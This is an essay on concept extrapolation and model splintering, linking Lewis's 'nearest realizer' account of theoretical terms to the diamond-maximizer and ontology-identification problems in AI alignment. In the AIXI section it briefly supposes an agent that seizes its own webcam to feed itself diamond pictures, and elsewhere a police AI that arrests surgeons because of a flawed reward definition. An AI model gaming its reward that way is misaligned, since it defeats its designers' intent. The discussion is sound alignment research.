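# Concept extrapolation, model splintering and the search for the nearest realizer of a term

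## Concepts whose usual features come apart

Concept extrapolation is the task of extending a concept learned in one setting to a wider setting, where the features that used to identify it no longer occur together. Scientists face this task when a better theory replaces the one that introduced a term. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) face it when a system has to pursue a goal in situations that nobody foresaw. For example, "total rest mass" refers to one clear quantity in Newtonian mechanics, but in special relativity it is no longer obvious which of several quantities the term should refer to.

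### Rest mass before and after relativity

The rest mass of a body is the mass that an observer at rest relative to it would measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Equivalence of Mass and Energy* equates it with the body's inertia, its tendency to resist changes in velocity. *The concept of mass (mass, energy, relativity)* (Okun', 1989) lists six properties that mass has in Newton's theory. Mass measures the amount of matter in a body, measures the body's inertia, and is the source of gravitational attraction. The mass of a composite body is the sum of the masses of its parts, the mass of an isolated system stays constant over time, and all observers in uniform motion agree on a body's mass. Nobody working within Newton's theory has to decide which of these properties defines mass, because whatever has one of them has them all. A vase has the same mass as its fragments, and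 two cars have the same total mass whether they are parked or driving towards each other.

In special relativity the mass *m* of a system depends on its total energy *E* and its total momentum *p*:

*m*²*c*⁴ = *E*² − *p*²*c*²

where *c* is the speed of light. The energies of free particles add up, and so do their momenta, but their masses do not. The simplest case that Okun' gives is a pair of photons, particles of light with no mass, each with the same energy *e*. If they fly in opposite directions their momenta cancel, the total energy is 2*e*, and the pair has a mass of 2*e*/*c*². If they fly side by side, the two terms on the right of the equation are equal and the pair has no mass at all.

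So "the mass of the whole" and "the sum of the masses of the parts" are now different quantities. Many textbooks use a third, "relativistic mass", which is the total energy divided by *c*². Each candidate keeps two of the Newtonian properties in the table below and loses one.

| Candidate for "total mass" | Equals the sum over the parts? | Constant in an isolated system? | Same for all observers in uniform motion? |
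|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the whole system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of the rest masses of the parts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relativistic mass | Yes, for free particles | Yes | No |

The "No" in the second row comes from reactions between particles. When an electron meets its antiparticle, the positron, the two can turn into a pair of photons. The sum of the parts' masses then drops to zero, but the mass of the whole system does not change.

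At high speeds, inertia and gravitation are less clearly defined than the properties in the table, because both depend on direction. By the relativistic formula, the ratio of force to acceleration for a body moving at 80 per cent of the speed of light is nearly three times as large when the body is pushed along its path as when it is pushed across it. The gravitational pull on a photon travelling horizontally is twice the pull on one falling straight down. Okun' concludes that neither "inertial mass" nor "gravitational mass" has a clear meaning for fast bodies.

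These discrepancies had not shown up earlier because they are minute in everyday conditions. Burning methane in a kitchen stove changes the mass of the ingredients by about one part in ten billion. Even the nucleus of heavy hydrogen, a tightly bound proton and neutron, is only about 0.1 per cent lighter than its parts.

Physicists more or less settled on an answer. Okun' holds that the first candidate, the mass of the whole system, is the quantity Newton's mechanics dealt with, and that relativistic mass should be abandoned. The philosopher McQueen (2015) agrees in *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment*. He holds that Newton's word "mass" always referred to rest mass, and that Newton was wrong to believe that the masses of a system's parts add up to the mass of the whole. But physics alone can't show that the old word meant this quantity because the quantity keeps most of the old properties.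 That conclusion also needs an account of how a word introduced by a mistaken theory can name anything.

### Wolves on snow

A computer program can end up in a similar position without any revolution in physics. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in the short primer *Concept Extrapolation*, imagine a set of pictures labelled as wolves, all on snow, and another labelled as foxes, all on grass. An engineer uses them to train a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into labelled groups and adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. The classifier could match them by telling wolves from foxes or by telling white from green, and it tends to settle on the colour rule because that is simpler. It then labels all the training pictures correctly but mistakes a wolf on grass for a fox.

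Every wolf in the program's pictures stood on snow, so the labels fit "wolf" and "snowy background" equally well, and it would be a little unfair to say that the program got the concept wrong. The primer also cites a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. This made it useless for finding untreated patients.

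Franklin and colleagues attribute this problem to the nature of concepts, arguing that all human concepts except mathematical ones refer to collections of correlated features and not to anything fundamental. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who co-wrote the primer, were more cautious in an earlier post, claiming this only of "most" descriptive labels. Rest mass is a reason to be careful about the mathematical exception. It is about as thoroughly formalised as a scientific concept can be, yet its usual features still separated. The sum of a list of numbers is the same in any theory, but that does not determine which physical quantity the numbers should measure.

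Concepts that matter to people look even more like bundles of features. The post *Reward splintering for AI design* uses happiness as an example. Happiness goes with a sense of well-being, genuine smiles, certain chemicals in the brain and answering "I am happy" in surveys. It also goes with conditions so familiar that people don't think to list them, such as being a biological creature and remaining the same individual from one day to the next. A sufficiently capable AI could produce some of these features without the others.

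### The vocabulary

Some terms from AI research help in comparing mass with wolves. A *feature* is a property that a model uses to tell situations apart, such as the colour of a background or the temperature of a gas. A *world-model* is an agent's representation of what exists and how it behaves. The agent may be a person, a scientific community or a machine, and the model may be a set of equations or the inner workings of a trained program.

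The *ontology* of a world-model is the set of kinds and properties it uses to describe the world. Armstrong's slides *"Generalised" models* list the ontologies of successive physical theories: elements and natural motions for Aristotle; force, mass and acceleration for Newton; then curved space-time; then the abstract spaces of quantum mechanics. A familiar concept may have no obvious place in a new ontology. The introduction to his collected posts, *Concept Extrapolation*, mentions the task of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

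A situation is *out of distribution* for a system if it is unlike the situations the system learned from. A wolf on grass is out of distribution for the classifier, although it is ordinary to anyone who knows wolves.

A *reward function* is a rule that assigns each situation a number, which designers build the agent to make large. Reward functions are why muddled concepts worry people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI whose makers define death, as people did before the twentieth century, as the stopping of the heart. That definition did no harm for a long time, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain occurred together. Now surgeons stop hearts and restart them, so the AI would arrest transplant surgeons. A person with an outdated definition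 of death would probably notice the mistake, but an agent that acts on the number alone has no reason to question the definition.

### New cases, new features and false theories

The wolf, the stopped heart and rest mass are slightly different kinds of problem, though discussions often treat them as the same. At least three different events can make a concept's usual features stop occurring together.

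A new case can combine features in a way the training pictures did not, as when a wolf walks onto grass. The classifier still has the same features and applies the same rule, all the old labels remain correct, and nobody has learned anything surprising about wolves.

The model can also gain features while the world stays exactly as it was. Armstrong's example, in the podcast interview AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, is temperature. People began with a single notion of how hot or cold it feels. Physics now has a precise quantity, the rate at which energy changes with entropy, and neuroscience has an account of the sensation, and both descend directly from the old notion. An iron railing and a wooden bench on a winter morning can have the same temperature and feel quite different. They always did. But a model that has both features contains two readings of "make it warmer"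 where the older model had one. (Anyone who believed that the iron really was colder held a false theory as well, so the boundary with the next event is not sharp.)

Finally, the theory behind the concept can prove false, as it did for rest mass. Unlike the other cases, this one involves errors about familiar examples as well as new ones. The mass of the vase was never exactly the sum of the masses of its fragments, so Newtonian physicists were slightly wrong about everyday objects as well as about photons. More examples of the familiar kind, described in the same way, would have repeated the mistake.

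New cases often lead people to adopt new features, which may be why writers don't always distinguish the two events. Surgeons created new cases of stopped hearts, and medicine responded by making the state of the brain part of the definition of death. Armstrong's post *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff* describes this process in general terms, saying that after enough unusual sightings it becomes worth a person's while to change their "language". Definitions in the literature also differ in emphasis, as Franklin and colleagues speak of a change in the environment, whereas Armstrong and Gorman speak of a move from one world-model to another.

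Armstrong defends treating all such changes together, and in the AXRP interview he places them on a continuum that runs from whether a repainted car is still a car to a change of ontology. This view has some merit, because after any of these changes the agent must decide which continuation of the old concept to adopt. However, the precautions differ. An engineer can prepare for new cases by collecting more varied pictures or building a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but new features require watching for the moment when the system revises its own model. Neither measure helps much with a false theory if the examples themselves contain the error. A commenter on the post by Armstrong and Gorman asked how their problem differs from the ordinary failure of a trained program to generalise, which machine learning researchers already study under several names. It may hardly differ when only the cases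 are new, and the distinctive difficulty comes from changes to the features or the theory.

### Two lines of work on one problem

Philosophers were the first to consider terms defined by a false theory. In papers from 1970 and 1972, David Lewis proposed an account of how theories define the terms they introduce, including theories that are not quite true. In his account, a term introduced by such a theory names whatever comes closest to fitting the theory, provided that a single thing comes closest and is close enough.

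AI researchers came to the problem by a different route. In the 2010s, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, began working on what they called ontology identification. Their standard example, which Armstrong credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a machine that should make diamonds but whose idea of what matter consists of may change. Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began posting about "model splintering" in 2020 and later worked on concept extrapolation at the company Aligned AI. Franklin, Gorman, Hal Ashton and Armstrong published their primer in 2023.

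The outcomes Armstrong describes fit Lewis's conditions fairly well. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether physicists could have carried inertial mass over into relativity in many ways, Armstrong answered "not really", though he allowed that they might have discarded some rivals. Relativistic mass looks like one of those rivals. Temperature has two successors. Armstrong thinks the four elements of the ancient Greeks have no real successor, even though some predictions made with them still hold, such as that a rock thrown into a pond will sink. Filan was not persuaded, and pointed out that he still talks about air and fire and that people mostly agree on which stuff is which. They disagree about how near a realizer must be to count as near enough, a question that Lewis's rule allows for.

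The alignment researchers mostly did not present their work as a theory of reference. Armstrong says in the interview that some of it can be connected to existing philosophical work, but he doesn't name any. Lewis's idea is that some properties are more natural than others and so are better candidates for a word to name. McQueen applies this idea to the word "mass" without considering machines. The connection between Lewis's rule and the alignment methods is therefore mostly an inference from the similarity of the two tasks.

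If the likeness holds, we can use Lewis's rule to assess those methods. A search for the nearest fit needs a statement of what the old concept involved, a set of candidates, a measure of how close each one comes, and a policy for ties and failures. We can then ask which of these alignment researchers have built and which are still missing. This matters most for the word "good", because people disagree about the old theory itself and a machine would act on whichever candidate it picked.

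## Lewis's rule: a term names the nearest realizer of its theory

In two papers, the American philosopher David Lewis developed an account of how a theory determines what its terms name. He worked out the logic in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis, 1970) and applied it to words for mental states, such as "pain", in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972). Most philosophers of science at the time thought people could not usually define a theory's new terms using only words they already understood. Lewis argued that there is a general method for doing so.

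### The detective's story

The 1972 paper explains the method with a murder mystery. A detective tells the guests gathered in the drawing room of a country house that three conspirators, whom he calls X, Y and Z, killed Mr Body. He says that X was Body's partner in the Ugandan gold fields seventeen years ago, and that Y and Z met last week in a bar in Reading. On Tuesday night, at 11:17, Y set a time bomb in the attic. Seventeen minutes later, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. As the bomb exploded, X fired three shots into the study through the French windows.

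The detective never explains the names X, Y and Z, and the guests have never heard them used this way before, so everything they know about what the names mean comes from the story. Lewis calls such words *T-terms*, because a theory T introduces them. All the other words in the story are *O-terms*, the old or original vocabulary. The guests only have to understand the O-terms already, and they needn't be able to analyse them. O-terms can include mathematical words or a connective such as "because", and they need not describe anything observable.

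Suppose the guests now learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. They will conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard, and Lewis holds that they must. The detective described three roles and reserved a name for whoever occupied each one, so finding the occupants is the same as finding out who X, Y and Z are. Lewis thought scientists identify light with electromagnetic radiation in the same way.

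### The method in symbols

Lewis writes the whole theory as one long sentence, its *postulate*:

T[t]

Here t stands for the list of new terms, which in the detective's case is X, Y and Z. Replacing each new term with a variable gives a formula that contains only old words:

T[x]

Anything that makes this formula true is a *realization* of the theory, or a *realizer*. Plum, Peacock and Mustard together are a realizer of the detective's story. The claim that the theory has at least one realizer is its *Ramsey sentence*, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey:

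∃x T[x]

The detective could have begun with "There exist X, Y and Z such that..." and his explanation would have been just as good. Every conclusion in the old vocabulary that follows from the postulate also follows from the Ramsey sentence. But the Ramsey sentence doesn't contain the new terms, so it can't give them a meaning. Rudolf Carnap, whose work Lewis was building on, used a separate conditional to do that: if anything realizes the theory, then the new terms name the parts of some realizer.

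Carnap's conditional leaves a gap if the story happens to be true of two trios, because it doesn't determine which of them the names belong to. Lewis closed the gap by requiring exactly one realizer:

t = ιx T[x]

The symbol ι means "the one and only", so "X" means "the first member of the only trio of which the story is true". "X" names nothing if there is no such trio, just as "the moon of Venus" names nothing because Venus has no moon. It also names nothing if there are two such trios, like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons. "X" still has a meaning in both cases. Hilary Putnam had objected that on accounts of this kind the terms of a refuted theory become meaningless, and Lewis replied that we know perfectly well whom "X" would name if the story were true.

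This definition lets us deduce that one thing is identical to another. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* gives the example of a biological theory that posits hormones, substances of unknown composition that certain cells secrete and that regulate certain reactions. Later, biochemists discover that substances with particular chemical formulas do all of this and that nothing else does. It follows, without a further hypothesis, that those substances are the hormones. To establish that nothing else does this, the biochemists would need to know, for example, that a certain gland secretes only one substance.

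### When the theory is wrong

If a realizer had to fit its theory perfectly, very few scientific words would name anything. Lewis therefore supposes that the detective has made one small mistake, and that Y really went to the attic at 11:37. The story as told is then true of nobody, but correcting or deleting the time makes it true of exactly one trio, and the detective was clearly talking about them. Lewis calls that trio a *near-realization* of the story.

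Lewis's general rule is that a theory's new terms name the parts of its nearest realization, provided that there is a single nearest one and that it is near enough. The candidate must therefore fit the theory better than anything else does, and fit it reasonably well.

Phlogiston fails the last condition. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning bodies gave off this substance, but Lewis judges that nothing comes near to realizing their theory. We say without hesitation that there is no such thing. He finds it absurd to say instead that phlogiston is something or other, but that we have no hope of finding out what.

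Allowing near-realizations also helps explain how scientists can revise a theory without changing the subject. Lewis considered the view that every revision gives the theory's terms a new meaning. These changes of meaning would be peculiar, because they would happen all the time without anyone noticing or misunderstanding anyone. Two physicists who disagreed slightly about the value of a constant would also be using the same word in different senses. The other view is that terms keep the meaning they had when they were introduced. This works only if terms can name near-realizations, because after even a tiny correction scientists no longer believe that anything fits the original theory exactly. It also has the odd consequence that historians of physics know more than physicists do about what "electron" means. Lewis thought both views could be defended despite their drawbacks, and hoped that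 the truth lay somewhere in between.

Lewis did not define nearness. In 1972 he called the notion of a near-realization "hard to analyze, but easy to understand" and left it there. In 1970 he had suggested a way around the problem. Given a theory T, we might find a slightly weaker theory T′ that follows from T and is true of exactly those things that come near to realizing T. We could then treat T′ as the theory that introduces the terms, and use the exact definition. In the detective example, T′ might place Y in the attic "late on Tuesday night", and the claim that it was 11:17 would become a further, false hypothesis about Y.

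Lewis used a general method to build a weaker theory of this kind for everyday psychology. He took all the commonly known claims about mental states and formed "a disjunction of all conjunctions of most of them". The resulting theory is true if most of the claims are true, even if a few are false.

### A story with twenty clauses

Suppose, for example, that the detective's story has 20 equally important clauses, and that a trio is near enough if at least 15 of them are true of it. There are 15,504 ways to choose 15 clauses from 20. T′ is the claim that all the clauses in at least one of these selections are true.

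Plum, Peacock and Mustard satisfy 19 clauses and fail only the one about the time. All 3,876 selections of 15 clauses that leave out the time are true of them. Green, White and Scarlet satisfy only 12 clauses, so no selection of 15 is true of them. X, Y and Z are therefore Plum, Peacock and Mustard.

Now suppose that new evidence raises the score of Green, White and Scarlet to 19, with a different clause false. The two trios are now equally near, so the names refer to nothing. This is slightly strange, because the case for Plum, Peacock and Mustard is as good as it was before. They have lost the names only because another trio turned out to fit equally well.

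The rule and the T′ device can also disagree, as they do if Green, White and Scarlet satisfy 16 clauses.

| Clauses true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard | Clauses true of Green, White and Scarlet | Who X, Y and Z are if names go to the nearest trio | Who they are if names go to the only trio that satisfies T′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 12 | Plum, Peacock and Mustard | Plum, Peacock and Mustard |
| 19 | 16 | Plum, Peacock and Mustard | Nobody |
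| 19 | 19 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 6 | 3 | Nobody | Nobody |

In the second row both trios satisfy T′, so T′ has no unique realizer, even though one trio fits the original story much better. T′ sorts candidates into those that pass and those that fail, and the information about which of them came closest disappears. Lewis could avoid this by choosing a stronger T′, perhaps with a threshold of 17. But to know that 17 was a good choice, he would already have to know how the two trios compared. A search for the *nearest* realizer therefore needs a ranking as well as a pass mark. (The last row is the counterpart of phlogiston.)

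### Six tasks

Applying the rule involves six tasks. All of them come from Lewis's account, though the division into six is not his.

1. State the role, meaning the theory that the term's referent has to fit.
2. Hold the other vocabulary fixed, so that the old words keep their meanings during the search.
3. Produce candidates.
4. Measure how closely each candidate fits.
5. Apply a threshold for fitting well enough.
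6. Check that only one candidate comes nearest.

**Stating the role** is easy for a new scientific theory, because its author writes down the postulate, but everyday words have no such author. For mental terms, Lewis proposed in 1972 to collect *platitudes*, claims that everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows, such as that toothache is a kind of pain. (Other philosophers later extended the method to moral words, a position called moral functionalism.) Lewis became less confident that collecting platitudes would be enough. In *Reduction of Mind*, he compared everyday psychology to grammar, since people can tell which explanations conform to its principles but can't state the principles. In *Naming the Colours* (1997), he added that there is no sharp way to tell what belongs to such an unwritten theory.

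The philosopher David Papineau thinks that this vagueness usually does no harm. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, sorts the assumptions about a term into those that clearly help to define it, those that clearly don't, and those in between. If the same thing satisfies the defining assumptions both with and without the doubtful ones, the term refers to that thing wherever we draw the line. For example, atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, and they also have nuclei. Nobody has to decide whether having a nucleus is part of the definition of "atom", because the same particles fit either way. The vagueness begins to matter when we discover that what satisfies the defining assumptions doesn't satisfy the doubtful ones. Before physicists found that space is not Euclidean, nobody had to decide whether a straight line was by definition just the shortest path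 between two points or also had to obey Euclid's geometry.

**Holding the other vocabulary fixed** sounds like a formality, but the method depends on it. The philosopher John Winnie had announced a proof that scientific theories cannot have unique realizers. Lewis accepted the proof and denied that it affected him, because Winnie allowed old words such as "bigger than" to change their application among unobservable things. With the old words fixed, most of Winnie's extra realizers disappear. (If nothing at all is fixed, a theory constrains little beyond the number of things that exist, an objection associated with the mathematician Max Newman.)

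Colour words show why a theory needs enough terms whose meanings are already fixed. Red is, roughly, the surface property that typically causes experiences of red, and an experience of red is the inner state that red things typically cause. If both expressions are new terms, Lewis points out, then green and the experience of green fit this theory just as well, as does every other colour paired with its experience. The theory must also include words that people already understand, such as "the colour of pillar boxes". Even that phrase only works locally, because the pillar boxes in Ballybunnion are green.

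Lewis says little about how the old words get their meanings, requiring only that people have somehow come to understand them. When he discusses how a later theory can absorb an earlier one, he also assumes that both theories introduce their terms using the same old words. A deep enough change of ontology could break this assumption, because the new world-model might contain nothing that corresponds to some of the old words either.

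Lewis offers no procedure for **producing candidates**. The guests simply learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard. In science, later research supplies the candidates, as in the hormone example, and also has to rule out rivals. Lewis imagines a theory that describes a machine only by how it moves from state to state. An engineer who later opened the machine could identify those states with arrangements of its parts, but could be sure only with a complete account of how the machine works.

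Papineau allows only natural properties and kinds as candidate realizers, because contrived ones would otherwise fit as well. Lewis's example of a contrived property, in *Reduction of Mind*, is being a club or a tub or a pub.

The least developed part of the account is how to measure closeness. The obvious method is to count the clauses that are true of each candidate, but Papineau mentions that this faces well-known difficulties. One is that the count depends on how the story is divided into clauses. Suppose that 15 of the 20 clauses are true of Plum's trio and 14 are true of Green's. One clause is that X shot three times into the study through the French windows, which is true of Green but not of Plum, who never fired a gun. An editor now splits it into three clauses: X fired into the study, he fired three times, and he fired through the French windows. The story now has 22 clauses, of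 which 16 are true of Green's trio and still only 15 of Plum's. Green's trio has become the nearest realizer even though the story's content hasn't changed.

Unequal weights would help, and Papineau prefers a score in which the more definitional assumptions count for more. Lewis had considered an extreme version, in which some platitudes are so important that nothing that violates them is even a near-realization. His example was the claim that nobody believes they are in pain without being in pain, though he neither endorsed nor rejected giving it that status. A weighted score also needs some way to set the weights. For his simpler division into three groups, Papineau suggests asking speakers what they would say if an assumption turned out to be false. They might answer that the thing doesn't exist, that the assumption was wrong about it, or that they aren't sure. The test is sensible, but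 it relies on people knowing how they would react to discoveries nobody has made yet.

**Applying a threshold** is similarly vague, and Lewis accepts this. In *Reduction of Mind* he allows a name to refer to something that deserves it imperfectly, and he expects no precise limit on how imperfect the fit may be. His borderline case is "dephlogisticated air", the phlogiston theorists' name for a gas that supported burning unusually well. He supposes it is indeterminate whether this expression refers to oxygen or to nothing.

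Papineau compares "caloric" with "electricity". Scientists once wrongly took both to be fluids that flowed between bodies, yet we now say that electricity exists and that caloric does not. Papineau doubts that any principle explains the difference. He suspects that theorists kept the old term if they wanted to continue an existing tradition, and denied that the thing it named had ever existed if they wanted to break with that tradition.

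Lewis advises doing nothing about such indecision until it causes a real problem, because most of the possible problems will never arise. This works for speakers of a language because they can agree later on how to use the word. The advice is much less helpful to a designer who has to set a machine's goal in advance, if the machine will act on one interpretation before anyone notices that the goal was ambiguous.

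Lewis changed his mind about **checking uniqueness**. In 1970 and 1972 he held that a tie between realizers leaves the terms without a referent. He argued that scientists can reasonably hope for theories with only one realizer, and that choosing between two would be arbitrary. In *Reduction of Mind* he leaned towards treating a tied name as ambiguous. By 1997 he was combining his old view with that of the philosopher Katherine Bedard, who held that a tied term is indeterminate between the candidates and that a sentence is true if it is true on every way of resolving the tie. On the combined view, the term names nothing if the candidates are very different, and is indeterminate between them if they are very similar. In intermediate cases, it is indeterminate which of these outcomes holds.

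The difference appears in a case from the 1972 paper, where the story is true of two trios: Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and Green, Peacock and Scarlet. The original rule leaves "Y" without a referent, although Y is Peacock in both trios. On Bedard's view, "Y is Peacock" is true because it holds for both trios. Lewis's compromise is attractive, but it requires a measure of how similar the candidates are to each other, in addition to the measure of how well each fits the theory.

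Philosophers can also disagree about whether there is a tie. Papineau thinks that relativity left Newton's word "mass" with two realizers, rest mass and relativistic mass, because both fit the definition of mass as proportional to the amount of matter. Okun' and McQueen think there was only one. The disagreement may arise partly from how the Newtonian role is stated, since Papineau seems to work from a single clause of it, whereas Okun' lists six properties.

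### The causal alternative

Saul Kripke and Putnam proposed a different account, on which a word's referent depends on the word's history, not on what best fits a description. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody first attaches a word such as "gold" to some samples, and it then refers to everything with the same internal structure, which turns out to be having the atomic number 79. Other people learn the word from those who already use it. As Holton (2005) explains in a summary of Kripke's view of names, each learner intends to refer to whatever the previous speaker was referring to. Speakers can therefore have a badly wrong theory of something and still refer to it. Papineau objects that on this account "phlogiston" would refer to air without oxygen, when intuitively it refers to nothing. He adds that physicists named the positron and the quark before anybody had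 a sample. Lewis tried to absorb the rival account into his own by including the causal history in the description, so that a place name might mean "the place I have heard of under this name". The two accounts still suggest different instructions for a machine. A designer who followed Lewis would give it a theory of gold to match, while one who followed Kripke and Putnam would give it samples of gold and tell it to find more of the same substance.

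## The diamond maximizer and the ontology identification problem

Alignment researchers have considered both kinds of instruction, using diamond instead of gold. Their test case is the *diamond maximizer*, a hypothetical machine that turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. The article *Ontology identification problem* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, uses this example to explain *ontology identification*, the problem of making a goal refer to the same things in the world when the agent's ontology changes.

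Diamond is a useful example because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. This definition is slightly too broad, because the atoms in lonsdaleite, a rarer crystal, also have four carbon neighbours. Human values are much harder to define, so if we can't solve the problem for diamond, we probably can't solve it for human values.

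The task is to write a program for this machine, with several simplifications. The machine has unlimited computing power, and the rest of the world can't interfere with its hardware. It never reasons about its own workings and never meets other agents like itself. Two difficulties remain.

One difficulty, which Arbital calls *unknown substrate*, is that we may not know what diamond ultimately consists of. We could define a carbon atom by the six protons in its nucleus, and a proton as an arrangement of quarks, but something else may underlie quarks. The other difficulty, *unknown representation*, is that even if we knew exactly what diamond is, we might not know how to find it in the machine's world-model, which could be a mass of unlabelled numbers.

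### Why AIXI has nowhere to look

The usual starting point for an agent with unlimited computing power is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Each of AIXI's hypotheses about its surroundings is a computer program. The program takes AIXI's actions as input, and outputs a prediction of what AIXI will sense and how much reward it will receive. AIXI considers every possible program, gives shorter ones more weight to begin with, and shifts weight towards those whose predictions come true. For a single step, and in simplified notation, it then picks the action *a* that maximizes

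Σ P(*h*) × R(*h*, *a*)

Here P(*h*) is the current probability of hypothesis *h*, R(*h*, *a*) is the reward that *h* predicts for action *a*, and the sum runs over all hypotheses.

To get a diamond maximizer, we would replace R(*h*, *a*) with D(*h*, *a*), the amount of diamond that will exist if *h* is true and the agent does *a*. But R(*h*, *a*) is available only because every program has to output a predicted reward, and there is no similar requirement to output an amount of diamond. A program that perfectly predicts the images from AIXI's webcam might contain a model of every atom in the room, but AIXI still treats it as a black box, and there is no general rule for calculating a number of carbon atoms from the workings of an arbitrary program.

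In an extreme example from Arbital, the most successful program might simulate a large universe in which an intelligent civilization evolves, and then give that civilization a motive to predict AIXI's inputs. To calculate D(*h*, *a*), we would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, work out how its members think and look among their concepts for one that resembles diamond. We would also have to hope that they had already estimated how much diamond there is in AIXI's world.

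It is easier to specify a goal about pictures of diamonds, because pictures are among AIXI's inputs. But an AIXI that maximized pictures of diamonds would take control of its webcam and show itself lots of pictures, which it could do with very little actual diamond.

### AIXI-atomic and the giant computer

One way around the problem is to admit only hypotheses in which carbon atoms are easy to find. Suppose programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, as in about 1900. They build *AIXI-atomic*, whose hypotheses are all simulations of universes made of classical atoms. Each simulated atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. To measure diamond, the agent counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms.

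The design needs some patches. Classical physics wrongly implied that hot objects give off unlimited ultraviolet radiation, so the programmers add special rules until the simulations match everything they have observed. They also supply a fixed rule for turning the simulated light that reaches the agent's webcam into predicted webcam data. AIXI-atomic then works as follows:

1. It gives each simulated universe an initial probability.
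2. It compares the webcam data that each universe predicts with the data it receives, and adjusts the probabilities.
3. For each possible action, it counts the diamond in the future of every universe and averages the counts, weighted by the probabilities.
4. It takes the action with the highest average.

The problem arises when the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and would carry on making diamond. AIXI-atomic can't draw this conclusion because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus, so it has to explain the experiments using classical atoms alone. The simplest such explanation is that an enormous computer built from classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam.

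On this hypothesis, the things we call diamonds are only data inside the computer. The only carbon the agent's rule can count is in the universe outside the simulation, so the agent will try to maximize diamond there. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what the agent would then do. It would have no reason to make diamonds in our world, except as a means to something outside it.

Adding better hypotheses isn't enough to fix this. Suppose the agent also admits universes that contain nuclei, but its counting rule finds no type-6 atoms in them and returns zero whatever the agent does. Let these universes have a total probability of 99.9999 per cent, and let the rest go to the universe with the giant computer. The expected amount of diamond from action *a* is then

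0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × D(computer universe, *a*)

The first term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. The agent is almost certain that nuclei exist, but it behaves exactly as if it had ruled them out. Arbital therefore describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about diamond made of *fundamental* carbon atoms.

Lewis's rule would handle this case easily. The old theory held that carbon atoms form four bonds, weigh about twelve times as much as hydrogen atoms, make up diamond and graphite, and have no parts. Nuclei with six protons, along with their electrons, fit every claim except the last, and nothing else fits nearly as well. They are a near-realizer, so "carbon atom" refers to them.

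AIXI-atomic instead requires an exact realizer, and gets one by assuming a universe where the old theory is true in every detail. One of the detective's guests might similarly be so sure of the time 11:17 that, on seeing proof that Y went to the attic at 11:37, she decides that the real murder happened in another house and that this one is a stage set. Lewis separates the question of what the world contains from the question of what the term refers to. We answer the first from the evidence, and the term then refers to whatever in that world fits best. The programmers of AIXI-atomic treated these as one question when they required every hypothesis to contain something that fits perfectly.

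The missing step is *utility rebinding*, Arbital's term for revising the goal so that the part about carbon atoms now applies to nuclei with six protons. Arbital did not have even a candidate formula for this.

We can't avoid the problem by writing today's physics into the machine. People have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and there may be something more fundamental beneath them. A realistic machine would probably face the problem well before it discovered new physics. It couldn't simulate everything atom by atom, so it would need a model with several levels, using wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering. At some point it would find a more efficient way to represent diamond, and a goal tied to the old representation would no longer refer to anything in the machine's model.

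Arbital suggests that people can have a similar problem. Someone who learns that everything consists of atoms may despair because love, and even people, no longer seem to exist. Their desires evolved to respond to a familiar mental picture of a person, not to one of a cloud of atoms. On this view, they despair because they expect people to be fundamental, as AIXI-atomic expects carbon to be.

### Readable models, descriptions and samples

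One proposed remedy is to restrict the agent to hypotheses that people can read. For example, every hypothesis might have to be a *causal model*, a network whose variables stand for parts of the world and whose arrows show which parts affect which. This would be a much looser restriction than AIXI-atomic's. According to Arbital, one type of network, the dynamic Bayesian network, should be able to represent any computer with limited memory, so the agent could still describe worlds its makers had never thought of. The hope is that the network best explaining the data will already contain diamond as a category, perhaps number 803,844 in a list we know how to search.

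However, this flexibility may defeat the purpose. If a network can represent any such computer, it can represent one that runs some other, unreadable program, and running that program may be the simplest way to predict the data. We could then read every part of the network and find only the workings of a computer. Even if the list of categories is good, we still need a way to tell which one is diamond.

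The programmers could do this by describing diamond's structure. Arbital's example is a search for Ws, each made of six Xs near six Ys and six Zs, where shared Xs join each W to four other Ws in a tetrahedron. The description doesn't mention carbon, electrons, protons or neutrons. In this respect it is very close to a Ramsey sentence, although Arbital doesn't draw the comparison. The agent could run the search again whenever its model changed, so nobody would have to know in advance where diamond would appear in the new model.

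The search depends on recognizing "consists of", "near" and "shared" in the new model. These are the O-terms of the description, and if they could mean anything, far too many things would fit it.

Requiring an exact match would also exclude some of the carbon in natural diamonds. About 1.1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons instead of six. An atom in a natural diamond fits Arbital's description only if it and its four neighbours all have six neutrons. The chance of this is 0.989⁵, or about 95 per cent, so about one atom in twenty would fail the test. A more tolerant search could allow an extra neutron, but it would then need a measure of how much each departure from the description matters.

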